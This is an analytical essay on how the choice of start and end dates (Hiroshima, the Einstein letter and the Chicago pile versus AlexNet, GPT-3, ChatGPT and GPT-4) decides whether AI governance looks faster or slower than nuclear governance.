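# Choosing the start date when comparing the speed of AI governance and nuclear governance

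## The claim about speed and the dates it depends on

People who compare the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) with that of nuclear energy often look at how soon a state passed a law, opened an agency or joined a treaty after the atomic bomb or the modern chatbot appeared. Some conclude that governments have moved faster on AI than they did on nuclear energy, and others that they have moved far more slowly. This is usually because they count from different events, and often stop at different ones, rather than because they disagree about the history.

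Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison now appears throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and press coverage of AI. Her examples include a US commission's 2024 call for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the bomb. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI and found that they cover different periods. Several study the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945. Others begin with President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which proposed an international atomic agency. A scholar looking for lessons can reasonably choose whichever period suits the question, but someone measuring speed has less freedom because the choice of period largely determines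 the answer.

### Two accounts of who was faster

The case that governments have acted quickly on AI starts with the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within six months the G7 group of rich democracies had set up the Hiroshima AI Process to study such systems, and by the end of 2023, according to Lawfare, it had produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers. On 2 November 2023 the United Kingdom launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) credits ChatGPT with spurring policymakers to act, and describes how the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union soon followed the British example.

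Nuclear governance looks slow beside that. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, legally came into existence on 29 July 1957, almost twelve years later. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the agency, also says in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the first international nuclear authority came more than a decade after the end of the war. Belfield (2025) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that new AI rules and institutes changed the landscape "in little over a year", while the international nuclear regime took decades. But he does not conclude that AI governance was faster. He expects a full international regime for AI to take about as long as the nuclear one did.

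The opposite argument counts from around 2012, when an image-recognition network called AlexNet set off the current wave of AI research. On this view, governments then left the field to companies for ten years. *The AI power paradox*, a 2023 essay, says that big technology firms had acted as sovereigns in their own digital realms "for the past decade" and that policymakers were only beginning to pay attention.

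After Hiroshima, by contrast, Washington moved at once. The physicist Alvin Weinberg was calling for nuclear regulation before a Senate committee in December 1945, four months after the bombings, a date that RSIS (2023), a Singapore school of international studies, gives in its own comparison of the two technologies. The United States had an atomic energy statute 360 days after Hiroshima. In the same twelve months it proposed that the United Nations (UN) control nuclear resources, an episode that the Financial Times' *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* holds up as a model for AI. (The same article puts the wait for a peaceful nuclear order in decades, so a reader could quote it for either side.)

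All of these dates are correct. Moving the AI start date from 2022 back to 2012 lengthens the wait for the British institute from eleven months to about eleven years, which accounts for much of the disagreement. Less obviously, the two sides also differ in where they stop counting. People who call AI governance fast tend to end the AI count at a national testing institute and the nuclear count at an international inspectorate. If the nuclear count ends instead at the American statute of 1946, the wait drops from twelve years to just under one, about the same as the wait from ChatGPT to the British institute. In that version of the argument, the difference in speed comes almost entirely from the choice of end points and very little from starting at ChatGPT.

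Three terms help to keep these choices apart:

- The **start date** is the event from which one counts the wait for governance.
- The **end point** is the law, body or treaty whose arrival stops the count.
- The **interval** is the time from the start date to the end point.

AI governance was faster than nuclear governance if less time passed between its start date and its end point. A later start date or an earlier end point shortens the interval. For nuclear governance, the interval is 360 days if it starts with the bombing of Hiroshima and ends with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. To measure how much the start date matters, one has to choose the end points first and keep them fixed.

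### Comfort and alarm from nuclear history

People use these intervals to decide how worried to be. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, take nuclear history as a reason for confidence. They start from the premise that "We have governed global risks before" and want governments to do it again. Their confidence looks better founded if AI governance is ahead of the nuclear timetable than if it is behind, since the world got through a slower response last time.

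Others see a warning in the same history. A writer in The Japan Times (2023) argued that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came "23 years too late", and that some minimal rules just after the Second World War might have made nuclear disarmament achievable. That figure counts from 1945 to the year states began to sign the treaty. Counting from the discovery of fission would make it thirty years.

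Even if AI governance has moved faster than nuclear governance did, that would not settle every worry about pace. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, complain that AI capabilities are advancing faster than governments can legislate. They are comparing governments with the technology, and a government could act much faster than governments did in the 1940s and still fall behind AI.

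### The end points

For national bodies, the nuclear end point is the US Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946 (US Department of Energy, *August 1, 1946*). The Act set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Congress had spent nearly a year on the legislation. Legislators rejected an earlier bill, which the Army had helped draft, because it gave the military too much control (The President and the Bomb, *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*).

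Its AI counterpart is the UK AI Safety Institute. The British government launched it on 2 November 2023, during an international summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States announced its own institute the same week, and *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) lists the two as the first of their kind.

**UN bodies.** On 24 January 1946, the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution, which created the UN Atomic Energy Commission to draw up proposals for the international control of atomic energy. This body was separate from the American Atomic Energy Commission. The best-known proposal was the American Baruch Plan, under which nations would have surrendered the technology to an international organization. The Soviet Union rejected it, and Hatz's review attributes the failure to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and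 American domestic politics.

For AI, the end point is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025 with the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The United Nations calls it the first global scientific body on AI. Its 40 members assess evidence about AI and its effects.

The IAEA's end point is the day its founding statute came into force. According to the IAEA's *Statute*, a conference at UN headquarters approved the text on 23 October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) dates the document to 26 October 1956, the day it opened for signature, but gives the same date for its entry into force.

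The last end point is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force on 5 March 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and all parties commit to negotiating towards disarmament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the treaty contains the commitments and the agency checks whether states keep them.

AI has no equivalent of either. No international body has the right to inspect AI developers, and no treaty limits which states may build the most advanced systems. In July 2026, Chesterman and Hall were still asking for a blueprint for an international AI agency. These counts are therefore still running for AI.

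The paired institutions differ greatly in power. The American commission took over the plants that had made the bomb, and the Act gave the government ownership of reactors and the commission control of technical information. Mohanty and Bharadwaj point out that the British institute has no regulatory powers. However, the EU's AI Office, which they count as a sister body, can enforce the EU's AI Act. The UN's nuclear commission was negotiating over who should control a weapon, whereas the UN's AI panel writes scientific assessments. The IAEA is also weaker than its reputation suggests. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* that it can inspect facilities and report violations to the UN Security Council, but cannot impose a penalty itself.

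A stricter comparison would match the American Act of 1946 with an American statute on advanced AI. Congress had not passed a general one by August 2026, when a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, was still calling for a federal framework in Fortune (2026). Although the pairs used here are not equal, they stay fixed, so any change in the result from one calculation to the next must come from the start date.

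### How firm the end dates are

In the dates above, a statute counts from its signature, a national institute from its launch, a UN body from the resolution that created it, and a treaty from its entry into force. Each of the six could also be given at least one other date.

| End point | Date used | Other dates one could defend |
|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Act | 1 August 1946 | 1 January 1947: the commission takes over |
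| UK AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 | April 2023: the government announces the taskforce from which the institute grew |
| UN Atomic Energy Commission | 24 January 1946 | June 1946: first meeting |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 26 August 2025 | September 2024: UN members promise a panel in the Global Digital Compact; July 2026: preliminary report |
| IAEA | 29 July 1957 | 23 October 1956: the conference approves the statute |
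| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 5 March 1970 | 1 July 1968: opens for signature |

This matters more when the interval is short. Nine months either way makes little difference to the twelve years between Hiroshima and the IAEA, but it makes a large difference for the national bodies, where the intervals from Hiroshima and from ChatGPT are both under a year. Measured to the signature of the Act and the launch of the institute, they are nearly equal, at 360 days for nuclear governance and 337 for AI. Someone who instead chose the day the American commission started work and the day the British government announced its taskforce would get 513 days against 145, and could report that AI governance was clearly faster without changing either start date. Those alternatives are reasonable, because a law with no agency to carry it out governs very little, and the taskforce was already building up the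 staff and expertise that the institute inherited.

The UN panel's dates are similarly spread out. Member states promised the panel in September 2024 and created it eleven months later, and its preliminary report appeared almost a year after that. Globethics' *A sense of urgency and the fear of the unfolding dawn* describes the report as the consensus of 40 experts under Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa.

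Using an institution's legal founding date can also make it look effective earlier than it was. The IAEA came into existence in July 1957, but its first guidelines for safeguards (the checks meant to stop states diverting nuclear material to weapons) date from the late 1950s and early 1960s and, as Belfield notes, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. A comparison that measured when international inspectors could look at most of what mattered would need an end date well after 1957. Formal dates do have the advantage that anyone can look them up and nobody chose them with AI in mind.

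## Nuclear starting points: the 1939 letter, the 1942 pile and Hiroshima

The usual starting points for the nuclear interval are a letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, and the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. The interval to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1 August 1946 is seven years less a day from the letter, three years and eight months from the chain reaction, and 360 days from Hiroshima. The longest interval is about seven times the shortest.

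It seems reasonable to start counting only when someone who could have governed the technology had something to respond to. The start date then depends on who knew about each event at the time and what they could have done about it.

### The letter of August 1939

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, it releases energy and more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the reaction sustains itself. By the summer of 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in the United States, feared that German scientists would use such a chain reaction to make a bomb. According to the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020), Szilard and two fellow refugees initially wanted to keep the Belgian Congo's uranium ore away from Germany, and they approached Einstein because he knew the Queen of Belgium.

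The resulting letter went to President Roosevelt instead, and covered more. In the *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), dated 2 August, Einstein wrote that physicists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in the immediate future, and that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable, "though much less certain". He thought such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft but could be carried into a port by boat. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone he trusted to maintain "permanent contact" between the administration and the physicists. This person would keep government departments informed, look for a supply of uranium ore for the United States, and "speed up the experimental work" with private money and industrial equipment.

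Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt is a clearer starting point for the development of nuclear technology than for its governance. Einstein did not ask Roosevelt to limit who could do nuclear experiments or to approach other governments about them. His worry about the Congo's uranium ore could have led to a policy of keeping bomb material from rivals, but in the letter it became a request for an American supply.

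Roosevelt did not hear about the letter until 11 October, when the economist Alexander Sachs brought it to him at a meeting delayed by the outbreak of war. The Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter* reports that Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about the cost, but changed his mind over breakfast the next morning. His new Uranium Committee met on 21 October, but the first government money, $6,000, did not follow until February 1940, as Gosling (2010) records in *The Manhattan Project*, a history written for the same department. As a start date for governance, October is easier to defend than August, because no official could have acted on the letter before seeing it. The difference is ten weeks, which hardly matters in an interval of seven years.

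The science was not secret in 1939. Niels Bohr announced the discovery of fission, the splitting of the nucleus, at a conference in Washington that January. In March, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the government released in August 1945, a Columbia University physicist telephoned the Navy Department and arranged a meeting with Enrico Fermi, who was working on chain reactions. The Navy asked to be kept informed. Physicists kept publishing on uranium until mid-1940, when Vannevar Bush, the head of a new government research committee, stopped them.

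In October 1939, Roosevelt could have bought up uranium ore, restricted its export or asked journals to hold back results. Einstein had told him that Germany had already stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines. But it is hard to see how anyone could have written rules for reactors or bombs at that point. Even Fermi thought there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb".

The main reason to start in 1939 is that a head of government then first received a written warning and acted on it. The Nuclear Museum calls the letter vital because it led to the Uranium Committee. Singh, in *AI Has Its Einstein Moment. It’s Missing Everything That Came After*, treats it as the model of a successful warning. In his account, Einstein named the danger, the Manhattan Project existed within years, and countries were negotiating arms control within a decade. He thinks AI has had the warnings without the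 institutions. However, the institution that Einstein's warning produced was a bomb programme. Later in the essay, Singh credits Hiroshima with creating the political conditions for arms control, which is a later starting point.

The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the letter mattered much even to the bomb. His *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014) points out that Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and that by early 1941 the Uranium Committee still did not expect anyone to build a bomb soon. In his account the real push came from Britain, where the government's MAUD Committee had concluded that a bomb would be much easier to make than the Americans thought. Bush took this finding to Roosevelt in October 1941, two years after Sachs's visit. Wellerstein also explains part of the letter's fame. After the war, the US government slipped it into many early copies of its official account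 of the project, because it was harder for others to object to the bomb if a famous pacifist had thought it necessary.

If Wellerstein is right, people start at 1939 partly because the government later publicized that date. I would not rule the letter out for that reason alone, since Roosevelt set up a committee within days of hearing it. But the committee's job was to find out whether uranium was useful, and an interval that starts in 1939 includes several years in which officials were trying to make the technology work.

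### The Chicago pile of December 1942

On the afternoon of 2 December 1942, Fermi's team slowly drew the control rods out of a large stack of graphite and uranium, which they called a pile, in a racket court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. The graphite slowed the neutrons, making them more likely to split other nuclei, while the cadmium in the rods absorbed neutrons. With the rods far enough out, the reaction sustained itself. According to Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015), it ran for four and a half minutes at about half a watt.

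The experiment proved that people could start, control and stop a chain reaction. It also made plutonium look like a much more promising route to a bomb. Inside a pile, neutrons turn some of the common form of uranium into plutonium, which also splits easily and can be separated chemically. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later called the experiment the project's most important scientific event, according to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*. Roger Meade, a historian quoted in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Celebrating the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction from 1942*, describes it as "the crucial proof" that an atomic bomb was possible.

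The 1942 pile does not seem to have proved that a bomb would work. The pile was about twenty feet tall and worked with slow neutrons. A bomb has to be small enough to carry and needs fast neutrons, because with slow ones the metal blows itself apart before much of it has reacted. Gosling describes "a large theoretical gap" between the two. At the end of 1942, chemists had made only a microscopic sample of pure plutonium. In July 1944, the bomb designers had to abandon their first plutonium design because plutonium from a pile would have gone off too early in it, and the alternative seemed unlikely to work. The Hiroshima bomb used a rare form of uranium instead of plutonium, and plants in Tennessee separated it from the common form without needing a pile.

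The government did not wait for the result. The day before, Groves had told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. Roosevelt approved the full programme on 28 December, but Gosling considers that decision inevitable after the commitments of the previous year.

Very few people knew enough about the pile to respond to it. Forty-nine scientists took part, and their superior Arthur Compton reported the result to Washington by telephone in an improvised code. Chicago's mayor did not know about it, according to WBEZ's *Did City Officials Know About The Manhattan Project’s Work In Chicago?*. Even Groves had learned only a few weeks earlier that Compton was building the pile inside the city. He and a group of scientists took several days to satisfy themselves that it would not run out of control. The project later took the pile apart and rebuilt it behind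 concrete shielding at a nearby laboratory. The people running the project took these safety measures on their own authority.

A legislature cannot pass a law about something it does not know exists, and voters cannot press for one. Gosling sees this secrecy as an advantage for the project, whose leaders could make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". Harry Truman received his full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president. In December 1942 the few officials who knew about the project could have started to plan for peacetime control, but they could not have held a public debate or negotiated openly with other countries.

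The pile makes more sense as a start date for reactor governance. It was the first reactor, and engineers used it as a model for the large reactors that followed. A study of how long the world took to begin inspecting reactors might reasonably count from December 1942 to the founding of the IAEA. The pile is a much weaker starting point for the Atomic Energy Act, because Congress could not have known about it at the time.

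### Hiroshima and the politics of 1945–46

The atomic bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 killed about 70,000 people at once, and the death toll reached 140,000 by the end of the year. Within hours of the bombing, American radio stations were reading out a statement from Truman that explained what the weapon was. Many workers on the bomb project learned from the radio what they had been making. On 12 August the government published its general technical account of the project.

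The first nuclear explosion was the Trinity test in New Mexico three weeks earlier, on 16 July. It proved the plutonium design, but only people inside the project and a few leaders knew what it meant. The Hiroshima bomb used an untested uranium design, and its explosion showed everyone that the weapon worked. From then on any government or parliament could react, although not all proposed controls. Stalin launched a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb the same month.

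In Washington and at the United Nations, things moved quickly:

| Date | Event | Days after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1945 | Truman urges Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill | 58 |
| 20 December 1945 | Senator Brien McMahon introduces a rival bill | 136 |
| 24 January 1946 | The UN creates its Atomic Energy Commission | 171 |
| 16 March 1946 | American advisers complete the Acheson–Lilienthal Report | 222 |
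| 14 June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan to the UN commission | 312 |
| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act | 360 |
| 31 December 1946 | The UN commission votes on Baruch's proposals | 512 |

Legislators found the May–Johnson bill too military. Under it, people who broke security rules could face ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, and many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. McMahon's bill put five full-time civilians in charge. Groves opposed it, partly because it gave civilians custody of the weapons themselves, but the Senate passed it in June and the House in July.

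The international effort began just as promptly. The American, British and Canadian governments agreed on an approach in November 1945, and the Soviet Union accepted a UN commission in December. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the Soviets' one condition was that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where they held a veto.

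*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), written by American advisers, proposed international control through an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and control the plants that could make bomb material. Countries would need its licence for peaceful uses of atomic energy. The advisers left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

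Baruch, whom Truman had chosen to negotiate at the UN, kept most of this and added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, as international control came into effect. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the bomb first and discuss how to check compliance afterwards. Neither side compromised. The Americans would not disarm without inspections, and the Soviets said the talks could not be fair while only one side had the bomb.

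In the vote at the end of the year, ten members of the commission supported Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Backovsky and Bryson write in *Going Nuclear?* that the Soviet Union vetoed the plan, but it did not need to, since the plan could not pass the Security Council against Soviet opposition. The plan was effectively dead by early 1947.

A faster proposal would probably not have done better. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive, quotes Gromyko's view forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and did not expect Truman to give up his. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. Governments made a serious proposal within the first of the twelve years between Hiroshima and the IAEA, and most of the delay came after the two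 main powers had failed to agree.

Hiroshima is the best of the three start dates for comparing public responses, because legislators, voters and foreign governments all learned about the technology at about the same time. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes the Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis, who uses the same reference point when he asks whether AI is now in its "September 1945".

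A count that starts with a catastrophe leaves out any rules that governments make in time to prevent one. Starting at Hiroshima also makes the American response look faster than it was, because work on the Atomic Energy Act had started before the bombing.

### Wartime secrecy

Of the 2,556 days between Einstein's letter and the Atomic Energy Act, 2,196 (86 per cent) came before Hiroshima. One objection is that those days reflect wartime secrecy and are poor evidence of how slowly governments respond to a new technology. RSIS makes a similar point in defending the late start of nuclear regulation, arguing that the developers were building a weapon of war and kept it "under wraps".

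The objection is largely right about Congress and the public, who could not respond to the pile or the bomb project until they knew about them. Once they did, Congress passed a law in under a year. But the objection does not cover the whole period, because physicists were still publishing their results for most of the first year after the letter. The secrecy was also a decision by the executive branch. It may have been sensible in wartime, but a comparison meant to judge the whole government cannot leave out the years in which one part of it kept the others uninformed.

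The officials who did know could also prepare for peacetime, and eventually they did. Gosling dates serious American planning to July 1944, when scientists in Chicago wrote a "Prospectus on Nucleonics" that called for an international organization to prevent nuclear war. A government committee on postwar policy followed in August. In September, Bush and his colleague James Conant told the Secretary of War that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, and that only international agreements could provide security after that. By July 1945 a committee of senior officials and scientists had drafted a bill for a peacetime atomic commission. The Allies' Quebec Agreement and Bohr's appeals to Roosevelt and Churchill also date from the war years.

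The Chicago scientists wrote their prospectus nineteen months after the pile first ran. They probably took that long because everyone involved was busy trying to build a bomb before Germany did, and because until about 1944 it was unclear whether there would be anything to govern. Secrecy cannot explain the delay, since all of this happened in secret.

The preparation was useful, but less so than one might hope. Truman could back a bill 58 days after Hiroshima because a draft already existed. But its drafters had not been able to test it with Congress or most of the scientists it would affect, and it ran into trouble once those groups read it. Replacing it took until the following summer. The ideas about international control lasted better, and Gosling traces them from Bush and Conant to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. But the Soviet Union, whose agreement mattered most, had no part in the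 planning. Secrecy kept Soviet diplomats out of the discussion, but it did not keep the science from Soviet physicists, because Soviet spies had been reporting on the project since 1942.

The objection therefore applies only to some uses of the 1939 date. To measure how quickly Congress acted, it makes sense to count from Hiroshima and mention that officials had about a year's head start. A measure of how long the US government had the technology before enacting a law should include the earlier years.

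### Fission and the first Soviet test

Some people start earlier, with the discovery of fission in Berlin just before Christmas 1938. This avoids having to decide which letter or committee mattered most, and the date does not depend much on any one person. Wellerstein quotes the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who thought American scientists would have found fission within weeks if the Germans had not published. The discovery is probably the best starting point for a history of the science. As a starting point for governance, it has the same weakness as the letter to a greater degree, because nobody yet knew whether a chain reaction was possible. Starting there adds a little over seven months to the interval.

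Others might start with the first Soviet nuclear test, on 29 August 1949, because a treaty between rivals looks different once both have the weapon. The test ended the American monopoly that Soviet diplomats had complained about in 1946, and it meant that the predicted spread of the bomb from country to country had begun. From that date, the IAEA took seven years and eleven months. But the date can't be used for the American Act or the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, because both already existed and the intervals would be negative.

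## AI starting points: AlexNet, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4

The usual starting points for AI are AlexNet's win in an image-recognition contest in autumn 2012, the GPT-3 paper of May 2020, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The UK AI Safety Institute followed AlexNet's win by a little over eleven years, the GPT-3 paper by three years and five months, ChatGPT by 337 days and GPT-4 by 233 days. The longest interval is about seventeen times the shortest.

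All four events were public, unlike the Chicago pile, and a legislator could have read about the 2012 contest within days. For AI, it is harder to say when someone outside the field could have understood that there was something to govern.

### AlexNet and the 2012 image contest

A group led by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, to train and test image-recognition software. A yearly contest began in 2010. Under ImageNet's 2012 contest rules, entrants received 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and their software then had to label 100,000 new ones. The software could make five guesses for each photograph, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong.

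The winning team, from the University of Toronto, had an error rate of 15.3 per cent. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2 per cent, and the next two teams were within a percentage point of it. The Toronto team trained its best entry on some additional ImageNet pictures, but these explain very little of its lead. ImageNet's official results also list a Toronto entry that used only the supplied pictures, and its error rate was 16.4 per cent.

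The leading rival teams' software measured features people had chosen, such as local patterns of colour and shape, and then learned to sort photographs by those measurements. The Toronto system, later named AlexNet, learned from the raw pixels which features mattered. It was a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units, and training improved its output by adjusting the connections between them. It had 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*).

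Neural networks date to the late 1950s, but most AI researchers had given up on them by the early 1970s, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history written for the Computer History Museum. The Toronto team worked at a larger scale, with far more training pictures than earlier researchers had and with graphics chips, which can do many of the necessary calculations at once. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student, trained the network on two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house.

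People usually date AlexNet to 30 September 2012, the deadline for entries. The organisers sent preliminary results to participants on 8 October and published the full results on 13 October. A two-week difference is negligible over an interval of eleven years, so the usual date is adequate.

When Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence that October, experienced computer vision researchers were not convinced, according to Hsu. But Yann LeCun, who had worked on similar networks since the 1980s, called it a turning point. Within a few years, almost all the leading papers in computer vision used neural networks.

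Four years after AlexNet, on 12 October 2016, the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a broad review of AI that followed five public workshops and 161 written comments. As an example of rapid progress that had surprised experts, the report cited the ImageNet contest, where the best error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015. Most commenters advised against broad regulation of AI and thought that agencies could adapt existing rules, such as those on vehicle safety. The council judged that long-term worries about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy".

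In 2016, four years after AlexNet, US officials examined AI and decided to leave it mostly to existing regulators. That decision may have been wrong, but it means that critics who say governments ignored AI for a decade after 2012 are not quite right about the United States.

The best reason to start with AlexNet is that current systems descend from it. One of its three creators, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. A government that wanted to influence AI before companies had spent billions of dollars on it would have had to begin around 2012, and an interval that starts in 2022 leaves out all the years when it could have done so.

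However, it is hard to say what a government should have done in 2012. AlexNet could label photographs. A far-sighted legislator might have worried about automated surveillance, but nothing in the contest results suggested a program that could write essays or computer code. The date is also imprecise. The White House report dates the start of the current wave to around 2010, and a similar network from a Swiss laboratory won four smaller image contests in 2011. AlexNet is a good start date for a history of the technology, but for most of the eleven years between it and the British institute, even AI researchers did not know what was coming.

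### GPT-3 and the evidence about scale

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word in a text. OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), on 28 May 2020. According to the paper, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of comparable design. Its predecessor GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion.

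Earlier language models usually needed retraining on thousands of examples to do a particular task well. With GPT-3, a user could type an instruction and a few worked examples, and the model would follow the pattern without retraining. It answered 64.3 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly with no examples and 71.2 per cent with several. The higher score matched the best models trained specifically to answer such questions from memory. People also had difficulty telling its short news articles from ones that journalists had written.

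Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Averaged over 42 tests, accuracy rose steadily with size, and the larger models also gained more from examples in the prompt. This suggested that a company could get a more capable system by building a bigger one, without waiting for a new idea. The finding would have been useful to governments because it made progress more predictable and tied it to large purchases of computing equipment, which are easier to monitor than ideas.

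In 2020 it was reasonable to doubt that the trend would last. The researchers warned against treating the 42-test average as a rigorous measure, and GPT-3 still did poorly at some kinds of task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Experts noticed GPT-3 quickly, and on 14 October 2020 researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss it. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) summarised the discussion in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*. One participant compared the steady gains from scale to "a law of physics or thermodynamics". Others expected competitors to catch up within six to nine months, and participants widely agreed that the leading developers should use that time to set norms for the field. Someone suggested a law requiring people to disclose when AI had written a text. Some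 participants said that companies like OpenAI had no standing to decide for society how to deal with bias in the models.

By the end of 2020, about two years before ChatGPT, a group of specialists had discussed disinformation, job losses, bias and the possible need for legislation. Official responses to GPT-3 are harder to find. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published a report on 1 March 2021, nine months after the GPT-3 paper, but TWZ's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021) notes that Congress had already created the commission through the defence act for the 2019 fiscal year. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 without any provisions for general-purpose models. In Britain, a House of Lords committee announced an inquiry into large language models, as Inside Global Tech's *UK House of Lords Announces Inquiry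 into Large Language Models* (2023) reports, but only on 7 July 2023, more than three years after GPT-3 and 219 days after ChatGPT.

GPT-3 is probably the right starting point for measuring how long governments took to respond after a well-advised official could have seen the problem. The GPT-3 paper was public, its main finding was about the direction of the technology, and the experts who read it were already discussing what to do.

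The objection to starting with the GPT-3 paper is that few people outside the field had any reason to read it. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only with OpenAI's permission, so most politicians and voters never saw it work. The paper also appeared in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments were occupied with the response. The date is also slightly uncertain. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, puts the unveiling in July 2020, perhaps because outsiders had started to show what the model could do by then. Using July would shorten the forty-one-month wait for the British institute by a month or two.

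### ChatGPT as a public event

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Its model came from the GPT-3.5 series, and developers could already pay to use similar models. OpenAI had trained it further on conversations, using people's rankings of its answers to teach it which kinds they preferred. This made it much better at doing what users asked, but OpenAI had described the method earlier that year. The larger change was that anyone with an internet connection could now type a question and get a fluent answer.

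More than a million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its release, according to TIME, and by one estimate it had 100 million users after two months. Teachers, journalists and members of parliament could try it themselves, so they didn't need an expert to tell them that AI had changed.

Officials in many places responded during the following year. In June 2023 the US Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced a push for comprehensive AI legislation. In October the UN Secretary-General named the members of an advisory body on AI. Governments also changed how they dealt with developers. Mohanty and Bharadwaj write that before the Bletchley summit, companies normally just briefed officials on the possible risks of their most advanced models. At the summit, participating companies agreed to let others test those models.

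ChatGPT's release is the best start date for measuring how governments respond once the public is paying attention. Politicians, voters and foreign governments all learned about the technology within a few weeks of each other, and many of the institutions that people now count as AI governance came after the release.

If people choose ChatGPT as the start because governments reacted soon afterwards, the interval is bound to be short and cannot be evidence that governments are quick. One check is to ask which event an observer would have picked at the time. On 1 December 2022, few officials would have named a chatbot released the day before. Hiroshima has less of this problem because its importance was clear on the day Truman announced the bombing, regardless of what Congress did next.

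Starting at ChatGPT also assumes that governments became responsible for acting when the public started paying attention. As with Hiroshima, this is fairly sensible for an elected legislature, but less so for the parts of government whose job is to follow new technology. The White House had given a committee that job in 2016, so a measure of how well the US government as a whole followed the technology would have to start before ChatGPT.

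### GPT-4 and the warnings of spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. The company did not disclose the model's size, but it published test results. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent of human test takers, while the model behind ChatGPT had scored around the bottom 10 per cent. GPT-4 could also accept images. Such a large improvement in under four months gave people who had dismissed ChatGPT as a clever toy more reason to reconsider.

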